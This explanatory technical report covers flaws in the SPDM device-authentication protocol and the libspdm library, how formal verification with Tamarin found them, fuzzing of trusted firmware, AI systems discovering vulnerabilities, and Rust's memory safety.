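The CA-flag error is the most worrying of these for a product that lets customers install their own certificates. It matters less when the manufacturer signs every chain, because an attacker cannot alter a signed certificate without invalidating its signature. Vendors that ship libspdm in firmware have to follow security notices for both libspdm and the cryptographic library, and deliver new firmware when either has a serious flaw.

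## What did analysis of the SPDM protocol and its reference code find?

An SPDM implementation can read every certificate correctly and still accept a message at the wrong moment. In 2023 DMTF fixed an error of this type, rated 9.0 out of 10 for severity, that made a device treat an unauthenticated party as authenticated. In *Breaking and Provably Restoring Authentication*, Cremers, Dax and Naska (2024) describe how they found the error at CISPA, a German research centre for information security, while trying to prove the protocol secure, which they had expected to do.

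### How an SPDM session starts

The device that sends the first request remains the Requester for the whole connection. After negotiation, it can send optional queries, such as a request for measurements, or go straight to a handshake. In the handshake, the two devices agree on secret session keys and may check each other's identity. They then exchange encrypted application data, replacing the keys when needed, and close the session.

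One connection can hold any number of sessions at once. Each session's handshake uses one of three modes, depending on what the devices already know about each other.

In certificate mode, the devices perform a Diffie-Hellman exchange. Each picks a private number and sends the other a public value computed from it. Each then combines its own private number with the value it received, and both get the same secret, which an eavesdropper cannot work out from the two public values. This exchange does not show who is at the other end, so the Responder also signs the transcript, the record of the messages so far. The Requester signs too, but only if the Responder asks it to. Authentication is mutual if both sides prove their identity.

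The mode with pre-shared public keys uses almost the same messages, but neither device needs a certificate because each received the other's public key during manufacture.

In the third mode, both devices hold the same secret key from the start and sign nothing. DMTF considers this pre-shared symmetric key especially useful for devices that cannot handle certificates or public-key cryptography. A Responder does not need to store the shared keys, because it can recompute each one from the secret in its fuses and a value that the Requester sends.

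All three modes derive their session keys in the same way. Slightly simplified:

handshake secret = HMAC(zeros, starting secret)

finished key = KDF(handshake secret, direction, transcript)

The starting secret is either the Diffie-Hellman result or the pre-shared symmetric key. Near the end of the handshake, each side uses its finished key to compute an HMAC of the transcript. In the Diffie-Hellman modes, the HMAC shows only that both ends have the same keys and that nobody altered the messages. In symmetric-key mode, it is also the proof of identity, because only a device with the pre-shared key should be able to compute the finished key.

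| Mode | Starting secret | How the Requester proves its identity | Requester's final message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificates | Diffie-Hellman result | Signature, if the Responder asks for one | FINISH |
| Pre-shared public keys | Diffie-Hellman result | Signature, which the Responder checks with a stored key | FINISH |
| Pre-shared symmetric key | The shared key | HMAC with the finished key | PSK_FINISH |

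### What the Tamarin prover does

Cremers and colleagues used Tamarin, the same tool that Paradžik and colleagues applied to AMD's SEV-SNP. The user gives Tamarin a model of the protocol, a description of the attacker and a property to check.

The model is a set of rules, each with a condition, a label and a result. A rule for the Responder could have the condition "a handshake is under way and a FINISH message with a correct HMAC arrives", the label "Responder completes handshake" and the result "the session is open". Tamarin can apply any rule whose condition holds, any number of times.

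Tamarin's built-in attacker can read, drop and inject network messages, and build new ones from anything it has learned. But the model assumes perfect cryptography, so the attacker cannot decrypt a message or forge a signature without the key. A Tamarin proof does not rule out a buffer overflow or a timing leak in the code.

Properties are logical statements about the labels and their order. Tamarin calls them lemmas, as *AutoTam* (2026) explains. For mutual authentication with a symmetric key, the lemma is roughly:

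If a device completes a symmetric-key handshake with secret K and transcript T, then a device in the opposite role was already running a symmetric-key handshake with the same K and T.

Tamarin searches for a sequence of rules that would violate the lemma. If it rules out every such sequence, it has proved the lemma for any number of devices and sessions. If it finds one, that sequence is an attack, and *The Secrets Must Not Flow* (2025) notes that Tamarin provides it as a counterexample. Sometimes the search runs forever or runs out of memory, so it gives no answer. The user can then help by proving smaller lemmas first.

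### Four separate proofs and one complete model

In 2023 the same three researchers published the first formal analysis of SPDM, covering version 1.2. The protocol was too complex for them to analyse as a whole, so they split it into four models. One covered the optional queries, including measurements, and the other three each covered a handshake mode. The models had between 29 and 41 rules each, and the researchers used Tamarin to prove their main security properties. They noted that they had not examined how the modes interact.

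Their 2024 study combined everything in one model with 71 rules. Earlier Tamarin models of TLS 1.3, which secures web connections, and WPA2, which secures Wi-Fi, had 63 and 69 rules. The team analysed 42 lemmas: 13 for the security properties, 14 to help with the proofs, and 15 to check that the model behaved as intended. The work took three to four months, even with the earlier models as a starting point.

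The analysis was difficult partly because the SPDM 1.2 standard has no explicit state machine, meaning a complete list of which messages a device may accept at each point. The researchers had to reconstruct one from the standard's descriptions of the messages and the conditions for sending them.

Tamarin found an attack while the researchers were manually guiding it through an attempted proof of mutual authentication for the symmetric-key mode. In fully automatic mode, the search got stuck elsewhere and had not found the attack after four hours. The researchers then wrote a narrower lemma about this one scenario, which lets Tamarin reproduce the attack automatically.

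### Keys from the wrong mode

The flaw arose because the Responder stored a handshake's keys without recording which mode had produced them, so it would accept PSK_FINISH, the final message of the symmetric-key mode, even in a session that had started in certificate mode.

Anyone on the network can perform a Diffie-Hellman exchange with a Responder, because the Requester does not have to prove its identity at that stage. Both sides then have the same finished key. This is harmless in certificate mode, where a Responder that needs to authenticate the Requester also requires a signature. But when the Responder accepted PSK_FINISH after this exchange, it treated knowledge of the finished key as proof that the Requester had the pre-shared key. It then opened a session that it treated as mutually authenticated, with a Requester that knew all the session's keys but had never proved its identity.

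Cremers and colleagues confirmed the attack in an emulator running libspdm 2.3.1 and found that the flaw went back to version 1.0.0, from December 2021. The only other implementation available to them that supported symmetric keys, a Rust version of libspdm, had the same flaw.

The analysis did not include tests of commercial products. The harm to a real device would depend on what the device allows an authenticated partner to do. The flaw hardly matters if the device only reports its temperature, but it could matter a great deal if authenticated partners can change security settings.

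### Why signed measurements survive

A key-exchange flaw of this kind does not let an attacker forge a device's signed measurements, so a verifier that checks the signature and the nonce is as well protected as before. The device signs the measurements with a private key that the attacker never learns, and the session keys are not used in the signature. The attack also deceives the Responder, usually the device being inspected, rather than the Requester that collects the measurements.

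SPDM also permits unsigned measurements, which are less safe. A Requester might accept them because they arrived in an authenticated session. Their authenticity then depends on the handshake, so a flaw that let an attacker impersonate the Requester's partner could expose the Requester to false measurements. The 2023 flaw does not affect Requesters.

A Requester can misidentify the device it is talking to even when the signatures are valid. In symmetric-key mode, the handshake's HMAC does not cover earlier messages containing certificates, challenge responses or measurements, so the device that signed the measurements could be different from the one that opened the session. DMTF advises Requesters not to start a symmetric-key handshake after receiving signed measurements or a signed challenge response.

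### The four-case check

libspdm already had a yes-or-no flag called use_psk, which the Requester used to choose a handshake mode. The researchers proposed that the Responder use it too. It would set the flag when a handshake starts and compare it with the Requester's final message:

| How the handshake started | Final message | Responder's action |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric key | PSK_FINISH | Continue |
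| Diffie-Hellman | PSK_FINISH | Refuse |
| Symmetric key | FINISH | Refuse |
| Diffie-Hellman | FINISH | Continue |

Storing each mode's keys in separate variables would also have stopped the attack, as long as the code refused to use a missing key, but the modes would still have shared other data. The flag cannot distinguish certificate mode from the mode with pre-shared public keys, because both start with Diffie-Hellman and end with FINISH. Cremers and colleagues therefore recommend that implementations record the exact mode.

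DMTF added the fix to libspdm and to version 1.3 of the standard. Version 1.4 of DMTF's *SPDM Specification* requires a Responder that receives FINISH to check that the session began with KEY_EXCHANGE, the message that opens a Diffie-Hellman handshake.

Sources disagree about whether the old standard was also at fault. The official description in NVD's *CVE-2023-31127* attributes the vulnerability to libspdm alone, because the hashes of the session's messages should have failed to match and libspdm did not detect the problem. The researchers examined version 1.2.1 of the standard and concluded that it allowed the attack. Their case is stronger, since the standard had no state machine to forbid the change of mode, and DMTF then added an explicit rule.

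### What Tamarin proved after the repair

With the check in the model, Tamarin proved four properties:

- When a Requester authenticates a Responder, it is dealing with the device that holds the private key for the certificate it checked.
- The measurements that a Requester receives are the ones that the Responder sent.
- Mutual authentication works in all three modes.
- The attacker does not learn the handshake secret in any mode.

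The proofs took less than three hours of computing time. The lemma about measurements needed the most supporting lemmas, nine for the certificate version, probably because a Requester can repeat its queries in endless loops.

The attacker in these proofs can also obtain false certificates in the names of honest devices, but cannot take over a device's firmware. The proofs therefore do not cover a device whose private key the attacker has, as in Buhren and colleagues' attack on AMD's Secure Processor.

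One step in the argument also depends on a check done by hand. Many modern protocols, including TLS 1.3, add a tag to each key derivation so that keys for different purposes can never coincide. SPDM instead relies on the transcripts, which differ between modes in a few fields. Differences so deep inside the messages were hard for Tamarin to process, so the researchers confirmed from the specification that the transcripts always differ and then added tags to their model. They recommend adding tags to SPDM itself, which would make it easier to analyse.

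### Why the separate proofs missed the flaw

The 2023 proofs were correct, but each covered only part of the protocol. In the model of the symmetric-key mode, a handshake could start only with a symmetric key. No sequence of rules led from a certificate handshake to PSK_FINISH, so Tamarin could not find an attack that used that path.

Some theorems let researchers combine proofs about parts of a protocol into a proof about the whole. These theorems generally require the parts to be independent in ways that SPDM's modes are not, because the modes share keys and transcripts.

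Even a model with all three modes could have missed the flaw, because some tools encourage users to write each role as a fixed sequence, such as "receive PSK_EXCHANGE, reply, receive PSK_FINISH". In such a model, PSK_FINISH can arrive only after PSK_EXCHANGE, so the model already contains the check that the real code lacked. Cremers and colleagues avoided this by writing a separate rule for every transition that the standard allowed. They suggest re-examining earlier proofs for payment cards, Bluetooth and other large protocols in case those proofs rely on the same hidden assumption.

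Fuzzing might have exposed the change of mode too, though only if the fuzzer could construct final messages that no normal Requester would send.

### CVE-2023-31127: which products were affected?

DMTF released a patch about two months after the researchers' report, and the CVE entry for the flaw appeared on 8 May 2023. A device is vulnerable only if it meets all of these conditions:

- It acts as a Responder.
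- It supports both Diffie-Hellman and symmetric-key handshakes.
- Its symmetric-key handshake is the full version, in which the Responder contributes to the session keys and expects PSK_FINISH.
- It requires mutual authentication.

A simple device that supports only one type of handshake is therefore safe. General-purpose implementations, such as those in processors, are more likely to support several.

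The published records conflict on whether libspdm 2.3.1 has the flaw. NVD describes versions "prior to version 2.3.1" as vulnerable, which would make 2.3.1 safe, but adds that users of the 2.3 series may receive a patch in 2.3.2. OSV's *CVE-2023-31127* (2023) lists 2.3.1 as affected and 2.3.2 as the first repaired version. The researchers ran the attack successfully on 2.3.1, which confirms that it is vulnerable. A vendor that relied on the words "prior to version 2.3.1" could have left a vulnerable version in its firmware.

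OSV lists a score of 9.0 for the flaw, which makes it critical. NVD's own score was 8.8, just below the critical threshold, according to the security company Intruder. The higher score is based on an attacker on the same or a neighbouring network and harm that extends beyond the vulnerable component. NVD assumed that the attacker could be on any network but that the harm would stay within the component.

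### CVE-2023-32690: an unchecked exponent

In the second libspdm flaw of 2023, the danger runs from the device to the Requester. Cryptographic operations can be slow on a small chip, so during negotiation the Responder tells the Requester how long they may take. It sends an exponent, called CTExponent, and the Requester calculates:

time allowed = 2^CTExponent microseconds

An exponent of 20 means about one second. The field is one byte long, so a malicious device can send any value up to 255, but a 64-bit number can hold powers of two only up to 2⁶³. libspdm stored the exponent without checking it and used it when the Requester later sent a request that needed cryptography, such as a challenge. With an exponent of 64 or more, the calculation has no defined result in C, so the program could behave unpredictably.

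DMTF added a check in version 2.3.3. For users who could not update, GCVE's *CVE-2023-32690* (2023) describes a workaround of ending communication with any Responder that sends an exponent of 64 or more. This prevents the undefined calculation but still allows very long waits. An exponent of 40 gives nearly 13 days, so it is safer for a Requester to also set a much lower limit.

The original score for this flaw was 5.7, and NVD gave it 7.5. Both scores are based on a threat to availability only. A device could disrupt the program that checks it, but the published information does not suggest that the device could pass a check it should fail.

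### Which weaknesses remain in the standard?

In December 2024, after the repair, Cremers and colleagues said that DMTF had still not dealt with several weaknesses their 2023 study had found. They also criticised the standard for not stating clearly what its authentication is supposed to guarantee.

Vendor-defined commands were one of the main concerns. SPDM lets each manufacturer add its own requests, and the standard places few requirements on them. A badly designed command can undo most of the protocol's other guarantees. For example, if a manufacturer added a debugging command that returned session keys, the proof of handshake secrecy would no longer apply to that product.

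The researchers also objected to the rules for installing keys and certificates. The standard leaves the initial installation to the manufacturer, and version 1.2 lets a Requester install certificates later through SPDM itself. Version 1.3 went further in the direction they had warned about by allowing an unlimited number of pre-shared public keys to be set during a protocol run. They want such changes made only through well-defined procedures that others can analyse.

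Certificates that a Responder keeps after a connection ends pose another problem. SPDM's developers told the researchers that devices with little memory might keep certificates from different connections in one place. A certificate does not have to contain the device's identifier, so one device might be able to pass as another by using its own certificate from an earlier connection. The Responder checks a certificate's validity only when it stores it, so an expired certificate could also remain in use.

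SPDM 1.4 still allows a Responder to authenticate a Requester with certificates from "a previous interaction". The Responder chooses which of the Requester's numbered certificate slots to use, but the slot number does not identify the device, because every device can have a certificate in slot 0.

SPDM also became an international standard in February 2026, when ISO/IEC published *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026). DMTF wrote the text under its own editorial rules, and the ISO/IEC committee adopted it through a procedure for existing specifications. The standard still includes vendor-defined requests, as well as commands for installing certificates and changing key-pair settings. Its adoption therefore does not show that the researchers' objections have been resolved.

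### Post-quantum SPDM

A large quantum computer could break Diffie-Hellman and the signature algorithms in common use today. DMTF's *SPDM 1.4 Features Overview* (2025) lists support for ML-DSA and SLH-DSA to replace those signature algorithms, and for ML-KEM to replace Diffie-Hellman for agreeing on keys.

ML-KEM is a key encapsulation mechanism. The Requester sends a public key, and the Responder uses it to produce a secret and an encrypted copy of that secret. The Requester decrypts the copy, so both sides continue with the same starting secret without combining two public values.

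The 2024 proofs modelled Diffie-Hellman and SPDM 1.2, so they do not automatically cover this exchange or the other messages DMTF has since added. Tamarin cannot reuse a proof in a larger model. Cremers and colleagues had to redo their 2023 proofs when they combined the modes, and a proof for version 1.4 would require similar work.

The academic designs for post-quantum SPDM that Cremers and colleagues reviewed did not fill this gap. Yao, Matusiewicz and Zimmer left the security analysis of their 2022 proposal to future work. Yao, Hlayhel and Matusiewicz reported proofs for a 2023 design, but Cremers and colleagues could not access the proofs.

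DMTF says libspdm already supports all three new algorithms, but not through its Mbed TLS adapter. A vendor that uses Mbed TLS would have to switch to another library, such as OpenSSL, or write its own adapter.

### One codebase in most products

DMTF lists many projects that can include libspdm, among them NVIDIA's open-source Linux graphics driver, Arm's firmware for confidential computing, and EDK II, a widely used codebase for PC boot firmware. A mistake in libspdm can therefore reach products from companies with little else in common, as with the TPM reference code.

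Linux developers wrote their own SPDM code from scratch. During testing, Wilfred Mallawa found that it and libspdm handled the negotiation phase differently. The Requester lists the types of algorithm it wants to negotiate, and the standard forbids the Responder from including any others in its reply. libspdm always replied with the same list, whatever the Requester had asked for. DMTF corrected this in libspdm 3.1.0.

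The error came up again in July 2024, when another developer, Alexey Kardashevskiy, questioned the new Linux code because it appeared to expect a longer reply than it could receive. Lukas, a kernel developer, answered in the mailing-list thread *Introduce library to authenticate devices* that the fault was probably in an old copy of libspdm. Lukas wrote that most SPDM products are based on libspdm and are therefore "bug-by-bug compatible" with it. Two such products will work together even when both break the standard in the same way, and a new implementation that follows the standard may look like the faulty one.

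## What does fuzzing find in this firmware, and what does it miss?

DMTF tests libspdm partly by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Fuzzing is very good at finding memory errors in code that the inputs can reach. It is poor at finding errors that cause no crash, such as the SPDM flaw that let a session change modes. Locked-down chips also make it hard for outsiders to fuzz the firmware.

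### How a fuzzer works

Most modern fuzzers are coverage-guided, meaning they record which parts of the program each input reaches. Suppose an engineer wants to fuzz a network card's code for handling SPDM requests.

1. The engineer writes a harness, a small program that takes bytes from the fuzzer and passes them to the request handler as if they had come from outside.
2. The engineer supplies some starting inputs, or seeds, such as a valid request for measurements.
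3. The fuzzer picks a seed and mutates it, for example by flipping bits, changing a length or deleting a piece.
4. It runs the harness on the result and records which branches of the code were active.
5. If the input reached new code, the fuzzer keeps it as another seed. It then goes back to step 3.

Step 5 lets the fuzzer build a valid request gradually. One mutation can get past the first check and a later one past the second, whereas guessing the whole request at once might take a very long time.

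Many memory errors don't crash a program by themselves, so engineers fuzz a build that includes a sanitizer, extra code that checks memory accesses. AddressSanitizer, the best-known example, puts a forbidden zone around each block of memory and stops the program as soon as it reads or writes in that zone.

The harness also affects which errors a sanitizer can catch. In VMware's virtual TPM, the 2023 overwrite stayed inside an oversized buffer, so AddressSanitizer would not have reported it. If a harness had copied each command into a block of exactly the command's length, the memory that AddressSanitizer treats as off limits would have started right after the command's last byte.

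### Why attestation code is hard to fuzz

Suppose some firmware rejects every message with a wrong 32-bit checksum. Almost any mutation makes the checksum wrong, and a random guess is right about once in 4.3 billion tries. At 100 runs per second, a typical speed in one of the studies below, a correct guess would take on average:

2³² ÷ 100 ≈ 43 million seconds, or about 16 months

Coverage feedback usually doesn't help a fuzzer get past a checksum, because an almost correct checksum leads to the same branch as a completely wrong one. Nor can a fuzzer produce a valid digital signature by mutating inputs. The usual solution is to turn off the check in the test build, or to have the harness compute a correct checksum or signature after each mutation. Turning off the check lets the fuzzer test the code behind it, but leaves the check untested.

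Attestation code also expects messages in a certain order. An SPDM Responder accepts FINISH only after negotiation and a key exchange, so it will always refuse FINISH from a fuzzer that sends one message per run. The harness can put the program into the right state first, but this may hide errors. Fuzzing can never find the mode-switch flaw if the harness always prepares a certificate handshake before FINISH and a symmetric-key handshake before PSK_FINISH.

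### Fuzzing libspdm and libpldm

DMTF supports several kinds of testing for libspdm besides fuzzing, including symbolic execution, which works out what input would make the program follow each path through the code. libspdm is also in OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects.

GCVE's *osv-2024-221* (2024) records an error that OSS-Fuzz found in libspdm's handling of CHUNK_SEND. CHUNK_SEND, which libspdm supports from SPDM 1.2 on, lets a Requester send a long request in pieces for the Responder to reassemble. While copying data, libspdm read one byte past the end of a block of heap memory. The entry appeared on 31 March 2024 with medium severity, and by 6 April it listed a fix.

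A one-byte over-read would probably have gone unnoticed without a sanitizer. DMTF says that libspdm's core never allocates heap memory, so the surrounding code must have allocated the block. In a product, the contents of the extra byte would depend on where the vendor had put the buffer, as with the TPM flaws. The entry has no CVE number and lists no affected releases, so a vendor has to check whether its copy contains the fix.

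OpenBMC, an open-source project that makes firmware for server management controllers, fuzzes a related library called libpldm. PLDM is another DMTF protocol, which a management controller can use to update a component's firmware. OpenBMC's *Fuzzing libpldm* describes a harness for the component's side of an update. The first 1,024 bytes of each input control events around the library, such as whether a function it calls fails, and whether it next receives a message or continues with the update. The rest is a series of packets. The fuzzer can therefore explore long exchanges and unexpected failures, though it still has to produce packets that pass the early checks. Engineers can run the harness with three fuzzers and reuse inputs collected by one in another.

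A harness can fuzz a software TPM in much the same way if it first opens sessions and creates keys. A TPM chip is harder to fuzz because the tester normally sees only its replies.

### Three studies of security firmware

Researchers have published more detailed results for trusted execution environments, the parts of a processor that keep security code separate from the main operating system. The usual kind on ARM chips is TrustZone, which runs a small trusted operating system that hosts trusted applications for jobs such as checking fingerprints or storing keys. Like a firmware TPM, this code holds secrets and must handle requests from software it does not trust.

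In *LightEMU*, Shan, Nissankararao and colleagues (2023) first collected 180 reported TrustZone flaws from the US vulnerability database to see which ones fuzzing could catch. Of these, 146 were in trusted applications. After removing duplicates, they judged 83% of the application flaws to be of a type that fuzzers find well, compared with fewer than half of the flaws in operating systems and hardware interfaces.

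The 83% is probably too high for the flaws that remain. It covers only flaws that somebody found and reported, and memory errors are easier to find than subtle logic errors. The researchers also counted information disclosure as a memory error, although a program can leak data without one. Even a flaw of a type that fuzzing can detect may be in code that the fuzzer can't reach. In one Samsung application, the researchers classed 43% of the code as depending on complex conditions that a fuzzer would struggle to satisfy.

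One fuzzing tool runs trusted applications outside their protected environment, on an ordinary part of an ARM processor. The processor's tracing hardware records which code runs, so the tool does not have to modify the application. In tests on eight applications, the tool triggered three distinct crashes.

*SyzTrust* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2023) fuzzed three trusted operating systems on their own hardware. The systems, from Samsung, Tsinglink Cloud and Ali Cloud, are made for small internet-connected devices. The fuzzer ran on a PC, and a debug probe wrote each test into the chip's memory. A small trusted application then ran the test while the probe recorded the instructions the chip executed.

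Wang and colleagues also tracked the operating system's internal state. Setting up AES encryption may run the same code as setting up DES, an older algorithm, so a fuzzer guided only by coverage could discard one of the two. Their tool looked for bytes in memory that changed with the type of operation, treated each new combination of values as a new state, and prioritized rarely visited states.

The tool found 70 new flaws, and vendors had confirmed 28 of them when the paper came out. It reached 651% more states than the fuzzer used for comparison but was only 31% better at finding vulnerabilities, so most of the extra states did not lead to new flaws. It relied on the chip's own fault signals to detect errors, so it may have missed overflows that did no immediate damage.

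Phone makers' trusted environments differ greatly internally, but many trusted applications call the same standard functions for tasks such as allocating memory and encrypting data. In *TÄMU*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) wrote their own versions of these functions and ran the applications in an emulator, with a sanitizer for heap memory and no special hardware. The standard functions alone made 39% of the code potentially reachable. Adding ten of the 389 vendor-specific functions raised this to 90%.

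The emulator could run 67 applications, and the researchers fuzzed the 30 with the simplest input format in five 24-hour runs each. These runs produced 154 crashes, 42 from functions the emulator lacked and 112 from real errors. Those 112 came from 12 separate flaws, and the researchers found five more flaws while developing the tool. They reproduced 11 of the 17 on real phones. For five others, they had no phone that supported the application.

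| Study | Where the code ran | What the researchers fuzzed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shan and colleagues | ARM processor, outside the protected environment | 8 applications | 3 distinct crashes |
| Wang and colleagues | Development boards with a debug probe | 3 operating systems | 70 flaws, 28 confirmed |
| Mao and colleagues | Emulator on ordinary computers | 30 applications | 12 flaws |

The totals do not show which method is best, because the targets differed and flaws and crashes are different units. In the third study, the fuzzer reached only 22% of the code that could in theory run. It found no flaws in the 16 Samsung applications among the 30 tested, but this is weak evidence that they are safe, because it reached only 19% of their code. Each run also made only one call to the application, so the fuzzer would have missed any flaw that needed an earlier call to set it up.

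### Why outsiders often cannot do the same

All three studies depended on some form of access that many security chips block. Emulating firmware requires a readable copy. Mao and colleagues left out one of Huawei's trusted environments because its applications were encrypted, and Quarkslab had the same problem with TPM updates.

A researcher who runs the firmware on its own chip doesn't need to decrypt it, but still has to observe it running. Wang and colleagues used development boards with tracing enabled and could install their own trusted application. Makers often turn tracing off in finished products, and a researcher's test program won't run on a chip that accepts only signed code. Without tracing or a test program, the researcher can still send inputs and watch the replies, but gets no coverage feedback and may not notice memory errors.

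Vendors avoid these problems because they have the source code and the signing keys. But Mao and colleagues suspect that vendors weren't fuzzing these applications effectively either, because a fairly simple campaign found so many errors. A buyer therefore can't assume that the vendor has run the tests that outsiders are unable to run.

### Flaws that cause no crash

An ordinary fuzzer detects a fault only when the program crashes, so it misses flaws that don't cause a crash. These include the mode-switch flaw, the TPM slot-reuse flaw, the timing leaks of TPM-FAIL, and flaws that let a program accept a bad signature.

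A serious example of the last kind is CVE-2026-5194 in wolfSSL, one of the libraries vendors can use with libspdm. Claude, Anthropic's language model, found it in March 2026. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl* explains that wolfSSL used the algorithm named in a certificate to decide how to hash it, but used the type of the issuer's key to decide how to check the signature. It never checked that the two matched, so it could accept a signature over a hash that was too short. An attacker could use this to forge certificates.

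The CVE record published by GCVE lists only "reduced security" if the attacker knows the issuer's public key. That condition is easy to meet because public keys are not secret. Anthropic and wolfSSL's maintainers both rated the flaw critical. It affects only builds that also support certain other signature algorithms. The maintainers released a patch on 8 April, 13 days after the report.

Comparing two implementations can reveal some of these errors, as the frankencert study did for certificates. This method could have caught two flaws that OpenSSL announced in January 2026. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* describes a command-line tool that, with some algorithms, signed only the first 16 MB of a larger file and reported success. OpenSSL's own library would reject that signature when checking the whole file. In the other flaw, an encryption routine could leave up to 15 bytes at the end of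 a message unencrypted on processors with hardware acceleration. Comparing its output with that of a software version would show the difference.

Comparing two programs does not reveal a flaw they share. The Rust version of libspdm accepted the wrong final message just as the C version did, so comparing them would not have exposed the error. Comparison would also have been unlikely to find the wolfSSL flaw, because a randomly altered signature would almost always fail even the faulty check.

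A tester can instead make the test build crash when it breaks the rule. For SPDM, the build could record the mode in which each session began and crash if the final message belonged to another mode. For wolfSSL, it could crash whenever a hash had the wrong length for its algorithm. An ordinary fuzzer could then find both flaws, as long as its harness allowed messages in any order. But someone has to think of the rule first, and SPDM 1.2 had no complete state machine to copy it from.

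Finding timing leaks requires a different kind of test from fuzzing. The tester runs the same operation many times with different secrets and looks for statistical differences in how long it takes.

### What language models have found

OpenSSL's announcement of 27 January 2026 credits researchers at the company AISLE with finding all twelve flaws it lists, one of them jointly with a researcher at another company, Metadust. AISLE sells an AI system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities and says that this system found all twelve. The flaws themselves are not in doubt, but the credits name people, not programs, so the claim that the system worked autonomously depends on the company's own account. The security expert Bruce Schneier endorsed that account in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (2026), published in Schneier on Security.

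OpenSSL rated one of the twelve flaws high severity, one moderate and ten low. Most were memory errors or crashes that a fuzzer could in principle find, though some had gone undetected since 1998 in one of the most closely examined programs. Fort's *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months* reports that the same system had found a timing leak in OpenSSL's SM2 code in September 2025. Counting that leak, the silent encryption error from January and Claude's wolfSSL discovery, language models have now found examples of all three types of flaw that ordinary fuzzing misses.

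*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's own method in more detail. The researchers give the model a program's source code, a computer isolated from the internet, and a short instruction to find a vulnerability. The model reads the code, guesses where an error might be, and runs the program to test the guess. The researchers start many copies on different files, beginning with those the model rates most likely to contain flaws. Another copy then reviews each report.

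Reading the code can reveal bugs that fuzzing misses. FFmpeg, a video library, divides each frame into numbered slices and uses the number 65,535 to mark an empty position in a table. If a frame has enough slices, one of them gets this number, and the library can't distinguish it from an empty position and writes outside its buffer. Real videos have only a handful of slices per frame, and a fuzzer gets no useful feedback as the slice count rises, because slice 60,000 runs the same code as slice 600. Someone reading the code can notice that the slice counter has no upper limit.

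Carlini and colleagues also ran the model on about a thousand projects from OSS-Fuzz, so the code had already been fuzzed heavily. The model caused 595 crashes in the two mildest of five categories and took full control of ten fully patched programs. Two earlier Claude models had each caused only one crash in the three more severe categories.

Anthropic has also used AI to look for weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms themselves. Its *discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reports attacks on HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme, and on a shortened version of AES. The attacks don't affect systems now in use.

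These results are from software whose source code is public. Mythos Preview can also work on compiled programs without their source, so keeping the source closed protects firmware less than it once did if an attacker can obtain a readable copy. Encrypting the firmware still prevents that. To test its guesses, a model also needs an emulator or a suitable board to run the firmware on.

### Cheaper discovery for both sides

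Carlini and colleagues report that a thousand runs searching the OpenBSD operating system cost less than $20,000 in total. The runs found a 27-year-old flaw that could crash a machine remotely and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be. Even the total is a small expense for a chip maker and for many attackers.

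Independent discoveries show that a flaw found by one party is likely to be found by others. Fort reports that on 6 January 2026 AISLE told OpenSSL about an out-of-bounds read, and that Anthropic reported the same flaw 63 days later. AISLE also says it found six flaws in the download tool curl after OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had found none, so a clean result from one system does not show that a program is safe.

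Finding flaws is now faster than fixing them. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to open-source projects and knew of 97 patches, according to the dashboard quoted on Openwall. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 and knew of 629 patches. The share with a known patch had doubled to 12%, but the number without one had tripled to nearly 4,500. Most of the reports seem to be sound. Techzine's *anthropics mythos finds 10000 critical software flaws* says independent firms confirmed 90.6% of the 1,752 they checked. It also says some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

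Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more in the long run, as they did from fuzzers, but accept that attackers may have the advantage at first. Any such advantage could last longer for root-of-trust firmware than for most software, because computer makers often take months to deliver a firmware fix. Attackers can use a published fix to locate the flaw, and Mythos Preview can already turn known flaws into working attacks before most users have installed the patch.

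The best time for the vendor to fuzz the firmware is before the chip ships, when it alone has the source code and test boards and can change everything. Fuzzing this early matters most for mask ROM, because no later update can fix it.

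## How much do memory-safe languages help?

A memory-safe language prevents most memory errors from corrupting memory, including errors that fuzzing and code review miss. C, in which libspdm and the TPM reference code are written, has no such protection. Rust, whose first stable version appeared in 2015, is the most common choice for new security firmware. Like C, it compiles to small programs that can run without an operating system.

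### How Rust protects memory

Rust programs usually handle a block of memory as a slice, which is a reference to the block together with its length. If a program tries to read byte 300 of a 256-byte slice, code added by the compiler compares the two numbers and stops the program. This is called a panic.

The compiler enforces a second protection, ownership, before the program runs. Each value has one owner, and Rust releases the memory when the owner goes out of scope. Other code can borrow the value, but only if several parts of the program just read it or a single part has sole access to change it. Code that breaks these rules does not compile, which prevents errors like the use-after-free in AMD's SEV firmware (CVE-2025-0031).

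Firmware can't do all its work within these rules. To start a hash accelerator, for example, it has to write to a fixed address, and the compiler can't tell whether that address belongs to the accelerator or holds a key. Rust allows such operations only in blocks marked "unsafe", where the programmer is responsible for getting them right. A mistake in an unsafe block can corrupt data anywhere in the program, but auditors know which blocks to check for one.

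### The TPM length check in Rust

The TPM function at fault in 2023 forgot to subtract the two bytes of the length field. Here is the same mistake in Rust-like pseudocode, where `params` is a slice holding the parameter area:

```
let size = read_u16(&params[0..2]);
if size > params.len() { return Err(BadSize); }  // should be params.len() - 2
decrypt(&mut params[2..2 + size]);
```

If the parameter area has 100 bytes and the command specifies a length of 100, the faulty check passes, as it did in C. The last line then indexes a range ending at byte 102 of a 100-byte slice, so the program panics before it changes anything. The first line also stops the companion flaw, because an empty parameter area has no first two bytes to read.

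This works only if the slice has the right bounds. If the programmer had passed the whole 4,096-byte command buffer, a short command with a false length could have made the function decrypt leftover bytes past the end of the command without panicking.

### What stopping means for a device

A panic causes a loss of service where a memory error might have let an attacker steal keys. That is usually preferable for a root of trust, but anyone who can send the malformed command can send it again after each restart. A server without a working TPM may be unable to unlock its disk or attest to anyone. The 2025 flaw in libtpms had much the same effect, although libtpms is written in C.

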